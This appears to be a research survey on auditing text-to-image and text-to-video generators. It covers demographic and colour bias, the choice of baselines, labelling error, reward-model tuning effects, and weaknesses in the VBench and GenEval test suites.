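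The results of a bias audit need to be broken down by generator and prompt. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". DeepFace, an automatic face-analysis program, classified 61.5% of the people as women overall, but Gemini drew 94% women and GPT drew 71% men. GPT's results also depended heavily on the wording. It drew 99% men for "a human being", 64% for "a person" and only 27.5% for "someone". An auditor who tested two versions of a generator with different wording could easily mistake the effect of the wording for drift.

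An audit also has to measure each attribute separately. DeepFace classified about 96% of the people in both generators' images as white, although the generators had opposite gender defaults. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight generators and found that all but the oldest were fairly balanced by sex but showed little racial diversity. Neutral prompts miss biases that appear only when a prompt assigns roles. In its survey of bias types, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives the example of a generator turning "boy feeding woman" into a woman feeding a boy.

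Audits can also cover objects. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 generators released between August 2022 and December 2024, with three images for each of 100 objects. They used a captioning model to list what each image contained, then measured how evenly the unrequested objects were distributed and how far the contents differed from the prompt. They also used a separate classifier to check whether the requested object was there. On a score combining these measures, general-purpose generators became less biased over the period, while those fine-tuned for art and animation became more biased. The mismatch between prompt and contents fell from 0.56 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.53 in 2.1 and 0.49 in 3.5 Large.

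In that audit, "bias" includes both adding a tree behind a requested apple and failing to draw the apple. Vice and colleagues also removed common colour words from the captions because colours had distorted the results. A generator that began to paint every car red could therefore keep the same scores.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose men hold 80% of the jobs in some occupation. The reference model draws 70% of these workers as men, and the tuned model draws 80%. Tuning made the generator worse relative to equal shares, because its distance from an even split grew from 20 points to 30. Tuning also removed the generator's error relative to the actual workforce. The generator drifted by 10 points from the reference model.

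An auditor can measure skew by comparing a generator's output with equal shares for each group, which requires no outside data. Cho and colleagues did this using prompts that named professions that should not imply a gender or skin tone. To compare the output with population shares instead, the auditor must choose a population. For "a surgeon", this could be the surgeons of one country in one year, but "someone" has no obvious population. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* avoids this choice by defining bias as a measured disparity, without setting an ideal or a pass mark.

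Another possible baseline is the training data, which would show whether a generator exaggerates what it learned from. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) explains that this is difficult for LAION-5B, the web dataset behind Stable Diffusion, because its captions differ from the prompts that people write. Nobody can look up the right share for "lawyer", so the study measured changes in bias instead. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) did estimate a baseline for WebVid-10M, a video training set. It found slightly more women than men in clips of 42 everyday actions. The study tried to trace the behaviour of two video generators to that dataset, but ModelScope drew about 74% men and VideoCrafter-2 about 88%. Cai and colleagues suspect that the excess came from the image generators that these models were built on.

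The baseline for drift is a reference model, and the auditor has to choose which earlier model to use. NitroFusion, a fast image generator, learned from DMD2, itself an accelerated version of SDXL. *DefaultShift* measured a shift in default colours of 0.249 from SDXL to DMD2 and 0.163 from DMD2 to NitroFusion, but only 0.269 from SDXL to NitroFusion, because the two shifts partly cancelled out. A developer who audits each update only against the previous one can therefore overestimate the total drift, or underestimate it if many small shifts in the same direction each look negligible.

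### Labelling errors and sample size

Labellers make mistakes, and the mistakes change the size of the drift that an auditor sees. Suppose an automatic labeller recognises 90% of the women in a set of images (its sensitivity is 0.9) and correctly rejects 80% of the men (its specificity is 0.8). If the true share of women is p, the labeller reports

apparent share = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

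When the true share of women in the generator's images falls from 30% to 10%, the share measured by the audit falls from 41% to 27%. The audit therefore shows a drop of about one-third when the true drop is two-thirds.

An auditor who knows both error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true share, if the rates are the same for both versions of the generator. But tuning often changes the style of the images, which can change how well the labeller works. If specificity drops to 0.7 on the tuned images, the measured share rises from 41% to 48% even though the true share stays at 30%.

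Different labelling methods can also give conflicting results. In Balestrio's audit, DeepFace classified 38 of GPT's 1,600 people as Black and none of Gemini's, yet colour measurements gave Gemini's people darker skin on average. Balestrio suggests make-up explains part of the difference. Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush on their cheeks, and blush makes the measured skin colour redder and darker.

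Chance adds a second kind of error. To compare two shares p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, an auditor needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

images from each model, where p̄ is the average of the two shares. Detecting a move from 50% to 60% takes about 390 images per model. The imperfect labeller above would turn that move into one from 55% to 62%, and detecting it would take about 780.

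The formula assumes independent images. If tuning affects some occupations much more than others, ten images for each of 39 occupations do not count as 390 independent images, because the result depends on which occupations the auditor chose. Small samples also exaggerate skew within each prompt. With nine images per prompt, as in *DALL-Eval*, a generator that produced men and women with equal probability would still deviate from an even split by 14 percentage points on average.

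### Gender from preference data to tuned videos

Cai and colleagues traced gender and ethnicity bias through every stage of tuning, from the preference data to the reward models and the finished video generators. Their framework, VideoBiasEval, puts 42 verbs, such as bake, drive and pray, into fixed sentences like "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". A second set of 294 prompts also names the person's ethnic group, using one of seven: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. Each generator makes ten videos per prompt.

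Three VLMs label the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video. Each VLM's most common label across the frames becomes its label for the video, and the three VLMs' labels are combined. Three annotators checked 400 videos. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the combined labels for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, and their majority judgement matched the combined label on 99% of videos for gender and 83% for ethnicity. The gender labels are therefore much more dependable than the ethnicity labels. The annotators were confirming whether each video showed the group named in its prompt, which is easier than identifying a group without a hint.

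Cai and colleagues looked at pairs in the preference data in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. HPDv2, the data behind HPS v2, had enough pairs to compare 26 verbs, and people preferred men for 18 of them. In Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore, people preferred women for 11 of 18 verbs. These counts are weak evidence, because if a coin toss decided each verb, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. White people made up 43% of the ethnicity distribution in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but these figures reflect what the generators drew as well as what people chose.

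To test the reward models, Cai and colleagues generated 100 new images with FLUX for each combination of verb, ethnicity and gender, and had each model score them against a prompt that left out the gender. They rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and subtracted the women's average from the men's. The difference was −0.07 for CLIP, from which the other models started, indicating a slight preference for women. It was +0.60 for HPS v2.0, −0.10 for HPS v2.1 and −0.12 for PickScore. Only the HPS v2.0 result differed significantly from CLIP's. FLUX's men and women may also differ in lighting or attractiveness, so this test isolates gender less well than an audit with edited copies of the same image would.

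Cai and colleagues then tuned one video generator, VCM-VC2, with each reward model. They measured gender with the score (men − women) / (men + women), which is 1 if every video shows a man, 0 for an even split and −1 if every video shows a woman. They also trained two reward models of their own on 2.94 million image pairs, always labelling the image of the man as preferred for one model and the image of the woman for the other.

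| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference for men | Male-female score of the videos | Share of men | Same gender label in all frames | Same ethnicity label in all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.80 | 90% | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 0.96 | 98% | | |
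| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% | | |

The last two rows are the best evidence that a reward model's preference can change which people a generator draws. The two reward models were trained on the same kinds of image pair with opposite labels, and they moved the generator in opposite directions. HPS v2.0 also shifted the generator in the expected direction.

The sizes of the shifts are harder to explain. HPS v2.1 preferred women only slightly more than CLIP did, yet tuning on it cut the share of men from 90% to 61%. The model trained to prefer women had a preference more than seven times as strong, but tuning on it moved the generator slightly less. Tuning can turn a slight preference into a large shift, but that alone doesn't explain why the weaker preference produced the larger shift. HPS v2.1 may respond to other features that tend to accompany women in the video frames,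 or it may behave differently on video frames than on FLUX's pictures.

An audit of the reward model cannot replace an audit of the tuned generator, because even the direction of the reward model's effect on bias can change with the rest of the training. T2V-Turbo-V1, a published generator built on VideoCrafter-2, was tuned with HPS v2.1 and two video-text models. Its male-female score was 0.83, up from VideoCrafter-2's 0.76, so training that included HPS v2.1 produced more men.

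The last two columns show that people's apparent gender and ethnicity changed less often within a video after tuning. The ethnicity label stayed the same in all 16 frames for 57% of videos before tuning and 83% after tuning with HPS v2.1. Cai and colleagues conclude that tuning makes biased portrayals more persistent as well as smoother. The labels could be more stable because faces are steadier, because the videos barely move, or because clearer frames make the VLMs more consistent, and the stability score cannot separate these causes.

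### A score that improves when groups disappear

VideoBiasEval measures ethnicity with the 42 prompts that mention only "a person", which give 420 videos per generator. It defines each group's score as the group's share of the videos minus an equal share, 1/7. Since a share cannot be negative, no score should fall below −0.143. But the reported scores include −0.238 for the generator before tuning, and −0.367 and −0.429 for tuned versions.

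The printed scores in each row add up to zero over the groups that appear in the videos. That would happen if the calculation subtracted 1/n, where n is the number of groups present, instead of 1/7. The White shares in the table below were recalculated on this assumption and do not appear in the paper.

| Generator | Groups present | Printed White score | Recalculated White share | White score with 1/7 as baseline |
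|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCM-VC2, before tuning | 4 | 0.641 | 89.0% | 0.748 |
| Tuned with HPS v2.0 | 2 | 0.367 | 86.7% | 0.724 |
| Tuned with HPS v2.1 | 2 | 0.429 | 92.9% | 0.786 |
| Tuned with PickScore | 5 | 0.683 | 88.3% | 0.740 |

With HPS v2.1, the printed White score falls from 0.641 to 0.429, which Cai and colleagues interpret as better balance. But the recalculated White share rises from 89% to 93%. The printed score improved because Black and East Asian people disappeared from the videos, which left two groups and raised the baseline from 1/4 to 1/2. With PickScore, the printed score is the worst, although the videos include the most groups and the White share is slightly lower than before tuning. A generator that drew only White people would score 1 − 1 = 0, the value for perfect balance.

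A single video can change the White score. In a separate statistical comparison of the same generators, one video from the generator tuned with HPS v2.1 is labelled Latino, so three groups are present. The White score is then 0.595 instead of 0.429, although there are 390 White videos in both cases. The comparison lists a statistically significant fall in the score from 0.688 to 0.595, but the recalculated White share again rises, from 88.8% to 92.9%.

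The recalculation removes the evidence of an improvement, but it does not establish that HPS v2.1 made the generator favour White people. The count rose by only 16 videos, from 374 to 390, and the VLMs disagreed with the human majority about ethnicity in roughly one video in six. The gender results are unaffected because their formula has no such baseline.

An auditor can avoid the problem by fixing the list of groups in advance, giving absent groups a share of zero and publishing the counts. Cai and colleagues also report Simpson's diversity index, 1 − ΣP², which is the probability that two randomly chosen videos show different groups. It needs no baseline, and a group that disappears adds zero to the sum. With HPS v2.1 the index fell from 0.143 to 0.098, but the fall was not statistically significant in the separate comparison.

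### Default colours and backgrounds

*DefaultShift* applies the same kind of audit to objects, with the earlier model as its only baseline. It compares 14 accelerated image generators with the slower models they are meant to replace. Its 192 prompts combine 48 objects, such as a car, a cat and an umbrella, with four templates, such as "a photo of a {object}". Each model makes 64 images per prompt, or 12,288 in all. A VLM labels each object with one of 11 colours or "unclear", and the audit computes the total variation distance between the two models' colour shares for each prompt.

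Total variation is almost never zero in a finite sample, even when the two models are identical. *DefaultShift* estimates this noise by repeatedly drawing two random samples from the reference images and measuring the total variation between them. It subtracts the average from the observed value to get the adjusted score. In simulations with no true difference, the adjusted score was close to zero on average, but its intervals still indicated a difference 56% of the time.

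For significance tests, the audit therefore uses a stricter method. It splits the images in half, uses one half to identify which colours gained and lost, and measures those changes in the other half. It then swaps the halves and averages the results. Random differences in one half do not tend to recur in the other, so they cancel out on average. This method gave false alarms about 5% of the time. It detected a true total variation of 0.15 in 92% of simulations with 64 images per prompt, compared with 75% with 32 images.

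| Accelerated generator | Colour shift, VLM labels | Colour shift, human labels | Background shift, VLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroFusion, 4 steps | 0.303 | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| Turbo | 0.254 | 0.208 | 0.100 |
| DMD2 | 0.235 | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.060 |
| Lightning | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| LCM | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.028 |

The colour shifts across all 14 pairs ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Backgrounds changed less, and the evidence on viewpoint was inconclusive. Naming a colour in the prompt reduced the colour shift by 74% to 90% in the five generators tested, so most of the change was in the colours they used when the prompt didn't name one.

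Generators with similar distance scores could change in opposite directions, and the score alone would have made those changes look much the same. DMD2's share of grey objects was 12 percentage points lower than its reference's, and its share of objects in warm colours was 16 points higher. For FLUX.1-schnell, the grey share was 2 points higher and the warm share was 7 points lower.

Standard metrics mostly missed these shifts. Changes in CLIP score, aesthetic score, PickScore and two measures of visual variety each explained less than 5% of the differences in colour shift between objects. The entropy of the colour labels, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the colours, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 with the colour shift across six pairs of models. But entropy does not change when one dominant colour replaces another. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, entropy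 changed by at most 0.05 while the unadjusted total variation was at least 0.30.

The audit includes two checks of the VLM's labels against people's. In the first, 15 annotators labelled 300 images, with three judgements per image. The VLM agreed with the majority on 91% of the images with a clear colour and 87% of those with a clear background. The second check used 1,000 images from the six pairs in the table. The shifts were somewhat smaller with people's labels, partly because those labels used five broad colour groups instead of 11 colours, but the generators ranked in almost the same order.

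The checks support the four large colour shifts better than the two small ones. *DefaultShift* simulated a labeller that made more mistakes on the accelerated images than on the reference images. Five extra percentage points of error produced a false shift of 0.031, and ten produced 0.064. In the first human check, the VLM was 2.6 points less accurate on LCM's images than on the reference images, with an interval from 5.4 points more accurate to 10.6 points less accurate. A difference within that range could account for LCM's entire measured shift of 0.054 but only a small part of Turbo's 0.254. For both LCM and Lightning, the interval around the human estimate also includes zero.

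Colour shifts in generated images can make classifiers trained on those images less accurate. *DefaultShift* trained object classifiers on generated images and tested them on equal numbers of objects in each of six colours. Training on accelerated images instead of reference images lowered overall accuracy from 78.4% to 72.1%, and accuracy on the worst colour from 70.1% to 59.8%. When the researchers generated four times as many accelerated images as they needed and kept a set that matched the reference model's colour shares, overall accuracy rose to 76.4%. On a test set with natural colour frequencies, this selection improved accuracy by only 1.1 points, and the interval included zero.

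## What do test suites such as VBench and GenEval measure, and what passes unnoticed?

A bias audit finds changes only in the attributes the auditor chose to label. For a broader check, developers usually run a test suite, a fixed set of prompts with automated scores for several qualities. VBench is a standard suite for video generators, and GenEval for image generators. Because the prompts and scoring models stay the same, a developer can run the suite before and after tuning and compare the results. But a suite can miss a change or score it as an improvement, and its scores become less accurate as generators produce images unlike the ones its makers tested it on.

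### Sixteen scores for a video

*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) splits the quality of generated video into 16 dimensions, because a single number such as FVD doesn't show what a generator does well and badly. The seven dimensions in the quality group are scored without regard to the prompt. The nine in the semantic group measure whether the video shows what the prompt describes. The last column of the table gives each dimension's weight in the total score.

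| Dimension | What computes it | What the score measures | Weight in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | DINO, an image encoder | Similarity between frames | 12.3% |
| Background consistency | CLIP | Similarity between frames | 12.3% |
| Temporal flickering | Pixel arithmetic | Difference between neighbouring frames of still scenes | 12.3% |
| Motion smoothness | A frame-interpolation model | How well it predicts the missing frames | 12.3% |
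| Dynamic degree | RAFT, a motion estimator | Share of videos that move | 6.2% |
| Aesthetic quality | LAION aesthetic predictor | Predicted rating of each frame | 12.3% |
| Imaging quality | MUSIQ, an image-quality predictor | Noise, blur and over-exposure | 12.3% |
| Object class | GRiT, an object detector that also writes captions | Share of frames with the object | 2.2% |
| Multiple objects | GRiT | Share of frames with all the objects | 2.2% |
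| Human action | UMT, an action classifier | Whether it recognises the action | 2.2% |
| Colour | GRiT | Whether its captions name the right colour | 2.2% |
| Spatial relationship | GRiT and a fixed rule | Positions of the objects' boxes | 2.2% |
| Scene | Tag2Text, a captioning model | Whether its captions name the scene | 2.2% |
| Appearance style | CLIP | Similarity of frames to the style's description | 2.2% |
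| Temporal style | ViCLIP, a video-text encoder | Similarity of video to a description such as "zoom in" | 2.2% |
| Overall consistency | ViCLIP | Similarity of video to prompt | 2.2% |

Four of the quality scores measure how steady a video is. For subject consistency, DINO turns each of the T frames into an embedding d of unit length, and the score is

S = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ½(d₁·d_t + d_{t−1}·d_t), summed over t = 2, …, T.

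VBench measures subject consistency by comparing each frame with the first frame and with the one just before it. For background consistency, it applies the same formula to CLIP embeddings. For flickering, it averages the pixel differences between neighbouring frames, using only videos without visible motion. For motion smoothness, it removes every second frame, fills the gaps with an interpolation model, and measures how much the new frames differ from the ones it removed.

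A video in which nothing moves gets top marks on VBench's other four measures of temporal quality. Huang and colleagues noticed that this gave an unfair advantage to some generators, which made static videos even when the prompt described movement, so they added a measure called dynamic degree. RAFT, an optical flow model, estimates how far each part of the picture moves between frames, and the average of the largest 5% of these movements determines whether the video counts as static. The score is the share of videos that are not static. Each video either passes or fails, so if a generator's runners slow to a walk, its score stays the same as long as the movement remains above the threshold. A video in which the camera pans across a motionless person can also pass.

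To check VBench's scores, Huang and colleagues showed people pairs of videos and asked which was better on one dimension at a time. In every dimension, the generators' win rates under VBench correlated closely with their win rates among people. But the comparison covered only four generators, so each correlation was calculated from four points. It supports using VBench to rank generators that differ widely, but is weaker evidence for using it to measure small changes between two versions of one generator.

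### How the total is calculated

AISBench's *VBench 1.0*, a guide to running the suite, sets out how the 16 scores become one. Each raw score first goes through a rescaling,

normalised score = (raw − min) / (max − min),

with a fixed minimum and maximum for each dimension. The quality score is a weighted average in which dynamic degree has weight 0.5 and the other six dimensions have weight 1. The semantic score is a plain average of its nine dimensions. Then

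total = (4 × quality + semantic) / 5.

The weights in the quality group add up to 6.5, so dynamic degree, with a weight of 0.5, makes up 7.7% of the quality score. If all of a generator's videos moved before tuning and none moved afterwards, its quality score would fall by 7.7 points and its total score by 6.2, on scales of 100. Those are the largest possible losses, and higher scores for steadiness would partly offset them.

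For the four generators that Huang and colleagues tested, freezing every video would raise the steadiness scores enough to more than offset the loss in dynamic degree. The table below applies the formula to their published scores, then repeats the calculation for frozen videos, which get 0 for dynamic degree, 100 for each of the four steadiness scores, and unchanged scores for aesthetic and imaging quality.

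| Generator | Videos that move | Quality score | Quality score if every video froze |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 49.7% | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| ModelScope | 66.4% | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| VideoCrafter | 89.7% | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| CogVideo | 42.2% | 71.9 | 73.7 |

All four generators would improve their quality scores by producing still pictures. VideoCrafter, whose videos move the most, would gain the most because its moving videos were also the least steady. The semantic score would probably fall, since some prompts ask for camera movements and human actions, but each of those dimensions counts for only 2.2% of the total. Better generators have less to gain, and one that already scored 98 on all four steadiness measures, with 70% of its videos moving, would lose about 4 points of quality if its videos froze. But a drop of that size could have many other causes, so a developer has to check the dynamic degree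 score to know whether videos have stopped moving.

In VBench's total score, aesthetic quality counts twice as much as dynamic degree, the share of videos that move, so a 5-point rise in the aesthetic score offsets a 10-point fall in dynamic degree. The aesthetic score comes from the LAION predictor, which developers also use as a reward when they tune generators. After such tuning, the score is no longer an independent check, but a rise in it still counts as an improvement in VBench's total.

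### Variety and the people in the videos

VBench scores each video separately and then averages the scores. Most dimensions use five videos per prompt, but no score compares the five with one another. A generator that made the same video five times would get the same result as one that made five different videos of equal quality. VBench therefore cannot detect a loss of variety, although diversity metrics could measure it using the videos from a full run.

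VBench's 16 dimensions also don't measure who appears in the videos. If a generator's cooking videos showed only young white men, the human-action score would still record that someone was cooking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that VBench does not assess safety or equality.

Two successors address some of these gaps. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds tests for generators that animate a given image, and four "trustworthiness" dimensions that measure whether a generator treats cultures and demographic groups fairly and avoids harmful content. But the total score uses only the original 16 dimensions, so a generator can become less fair while its total rises.

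*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original VBench mostly tested "superficial faithfulness", such as clean frames and basic agreement with the prompt. It adds 18 dimensions covering human bodies, creativity, control, common sense and physics. For one of these, diversity, the suite generates 20 videos per prompt, which gives developers a direct test for a narrowing range of output. None of the 18 is specifically about which groups of people appear.

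### Blurred and collapsed videos

Because so much of the quality score measures steadiness, serious visual damage can lower it only slightly. *DisCa* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of accelerating HunyuanVideo, a large video generator. One method, PAB, saves time by reusing the results of earlier calculations. At its most aggressive setting, its sample videos were completely blurred or had lost their structure, yet its quality score was 76.1, only 6.6% below the original generator's 81.5. (The paper's discussion gives 6.3%, the figure its results list for another method, FORA.) At a milder setting that reused less, PAB's quality score was even lower, at 73.1.

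The weights help explain the small drop. A blurred video can still be steady from frame to frame, and only imaging quality, which makes up 15% of the quality score, directly measures blur. If imaging quality fell by 35 points and nothing else changed, the quality score would fall by the same 5.4 points.

PAB's semantic score fell much further, from 73.5 to 56.3, which is why Zou and colleagues chose the semantic score as their main measure. The semantic score makes up only a fifth of VBench's total, and it can also hide changes because gains in some dimensions cancel losses in others. In the fastest version of Zou and colleagues' own method, the scene score fell from 46.2 to 33.2 and the human-action score from 96.0 to 84.8, but the spatial-relationship score rose from 58.5 to 72.8, so the semantic score as a whole fell by only 4.2 points. Zou and colleagues attribute the spatial gain to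 better spatial awareness, but the scores don't rule out the possibility that the accelerated generator made simpler scenes, in which GRiT finds the objects more easily.

### Recognising an action without checking that it happened

*CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) exposed a different weakness in the semantic scores by scoring videos from an unfamiliar source, coding agents that write a program to draw the scene. For each of 120 VBench prompts, the study collected one video from each of two coding models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and one from MiniMax-H3, an ordinary video generator. Three annotators judged whether each of the 360 videos fulfilled its prompt.

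For the prompt "baby waking up", VBench gave an action score of 0 to a program-drawn video of a baby waking and stretching, and a score of 1 to a MiniMax-H3 video in which the baby stayed asleep. For a prompt that asked for an airplane to the left of a train, a correct program-drawn video scored 0 for spatial relationship, while a MiniMax-H3 video with no airplane scored high. VBench bases these scores on UMT and GRiT, which detect familiar content. A realistic baby in a bed can resemble the training clips for waking up even if the baby never wakes.

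| Evaluator | Agreement with people, all videos | Agreement, MiniMax-H3 only | Failed MiniMax-H3 videos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBench's scoring models | 71.6% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, eight frames | 92.7% | 87.4% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, eight frames | 93.9% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Accepting every video | 88.6% | 73.3% | 100% |

VBench's scoring models agreed with people less often than a rule that accepted everything. The sample exaggerates this because Zhu and colleagues chose half of the prompts from those where VBench had accepted one kind of video and rejected the other. The 71.6% therefore does not estimate VBench's accuracy on its full set of prompts. The last column better shows the kind of error. VBench accepted 24 of the 32 MiniMax-H3 videos that had failed, while the two VLM judges accepted 12 and 14, which is still more than a third.

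The two coding models show how a change of style alone could look like a change in ability. People judged that 95.8% of Astra's videos and 96.6% of Opus's fulfilled their prompts, but VBench accepted 87.5% of Astra's and only 59.2% of Opus's. Opus used minimal geometric shapes in 47% of its videos, compared with 29% for Astra. If tuning moved a generator toward plainer drawing, its semantic scores could fall even though it still did everything the prompts asked. A move toward photographic realism could raise those scores without any gain in accuracy.

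Opus's and Astra's videos also differ in motion and framing, so Zhu and colleagues made controlled edits to isolate single causes. They started from program-drawn videos that fulfilled their prompts and changed one thing in the program, which gave pairs of original and edited videos. In 50 pairs, the edited video no longer fulfilled its prompt. Ten of these edits redirected a moving object so that it missed its target, ten froze the actor, ten panned the camera across a frozen action, ten swapped left and right, and ten reversed time. In another ten pairs, the edit only shifted the hue, and the video still fulfilled its prompt.

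VBench's scoring models often gave the broken video the same score as the original. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored all 50 broken videos below their originals and accepted both videos in nine of the ten hue pairs. This is stronger evidence than agreement with people, because the judge had to respond to the event rather than the general look of the scene. But all the edited videos came from GPT-6 Astra's programs, and the judge may do less well on the subtler failures of a generator such as MiniMax-H3, where it missed 12 of 32.

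VBench's colour score also leaves out videos in which GRiT did not find the object, and it covered 76.9% of MiniMax-H3's clips. If an update made a generator fail on its hardest objects, those videos would drop out and the colour score could rise. A developer comparing two versions therefore needs the number of scored videos as well as the average.

### Replacing the scoring models with a VLM

*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) traces some of these problems to the scoring models. VBench shrinks frames to 224 by 224 pixels before it extracts features. A full high-definition frame has about 41 times as many pixels, so small distortions can vanish before any model processes them. VBench-2.0 uses a VLM instead, but asks it yes-or-no questions. The paper argues that the VLM tends to answer "yes" unless the failure is severe, which pushes scores toward the ceiling and makes generators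 hard to rank.

The WorldJen suite generates ten questions for each prompt and dimension, and a VLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answers each on a scale from 1 to 5 using full-resolution frames. The evaluation covered six generators and 50 prompts. Seven annotators made 2,696 comparisons between pairs of videos, agreeing with one another 66.9% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into a ranking. The VLM judge's scores produced the same order. Six generators can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance. However, the generators fell into three clearly separated tiers, from a small open model to leading commercial ones, and ranking them correctly is easier than detecting a slight change in one of them.

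WorldJen can also miss faults that appear later in a video. To score motion smoothness, flickering, physics and human bodies, its judge receives about 12 of the first 60 frames, which span roughly two seconds. Inbasekar and colleagues chose the opening because they expect motion faults to be clearest there. If a generator distorted people only after the third second, its score for human bodies would not change.

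### How GenEval aged

The makers of a suite check its scores against human judgments once, on the generators available at the time. GenEval shows what can happen when developers keep using those scores for years. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a bench", to test six abilities: drawing one object, two objects, a given number of objects, an object in a given colour, objects in given positions, and two objects in different colours. An object detector, Mask2Former, finds the objects in each image and marks each with a box. The program checks the layout from the positions of the boxes, then greys out the background and uses CLIP to identify each object's colour. An image passes only if every requested detail is right.

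Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's verdicts with those of human annotators on 1,200 images: 400 each from the generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and 400 from a search of web images. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, close to the 88% at which annotators agreed with one another. On the 860 images where the annotators were unanimous, the figure was 91%. The main errors involved objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and simple drawings such as clip art, which differed from the photographs Mask2Former was trained on.

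In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the check on eight generators released over about three years. They collected 23,226 judgements, three per image, and compared the share of images that people accepted with the share that GenEval accepted.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Human minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
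| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's detector and rules stayed the same while generators began to produce images unlike those Ghosh and colleagues had used to check the benchmark. The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel generated a dining table that looked different, Mask2Former labelled it a bench, and GenEval counted the dining table as missing.

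GenEval's ageing also changed its rankings. People ranked Gemini first, but GenEval ranked it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. GenEval showed no progress from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 3.5 Large, where people found a gain of 1.8 points. Papers often claim an advance from a gain of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, which is much smaller than most of the errors in the table. The true rate of wrong verdicts may be even higher than the table shows, because images that GenEval wrongly accepts offset those it wrongly rejects in the averages.

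GenEval also had little room left to measure improvement. When a language model first added detail to the prompts, as many current systems do, people scored all four of the newest generators at 94.8% or higher. They scored Gemini at 96.7%, while its GenEval score was 82.1%. A developer who saw only the GenEval score might think Gemini had 18 points left to gain, when it had about 3. Tuning on GenEval scores could close the apparent gap by making tables look more like those in COCO, without making more of them correct.

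### Soft-TIFA

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts and combines more details in each. Kamath and colleagues call each object, attribute, number and relation an "atom", and each prompt has three to ten. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Half of the 40 objects come from outside COCO. In the human evaluation, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, so generators again have room to improve.

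To score an image, a method called Soft-TIFA uses a template to write one question for each atom. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at the image, and the method records the probability pᵢ that the VLM gives to the correct answer. For a prompt with N atoms, there are two ways to combine them:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is meant to show whether the whole prompt is right, because one low probability lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. If a prompt has three atoms with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.45.

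The geometric mean penalizes a single failed atom less as prompts grow longer. With nine atoms at 0.95 and one at 0.10, it is still 0.76, although a person would reject the image. This may partly explain why the geometric mean was too high for all eight generators. Without expanded prompts, people accepted 31.0% of Gemini's images, while Soft-TIFA's geometric mean was 44.6. Its arithmetic mean for Gemini, 82.8, was much closer to the 84.4% of atoms that people judged correct. The geometric mean is therefore not a reliable estimate of the percentage of correct images.

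Soft-TIFA separates correct images from incorrect ones better than VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With the same VLM, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5% and VQAScore reached 92.4%.

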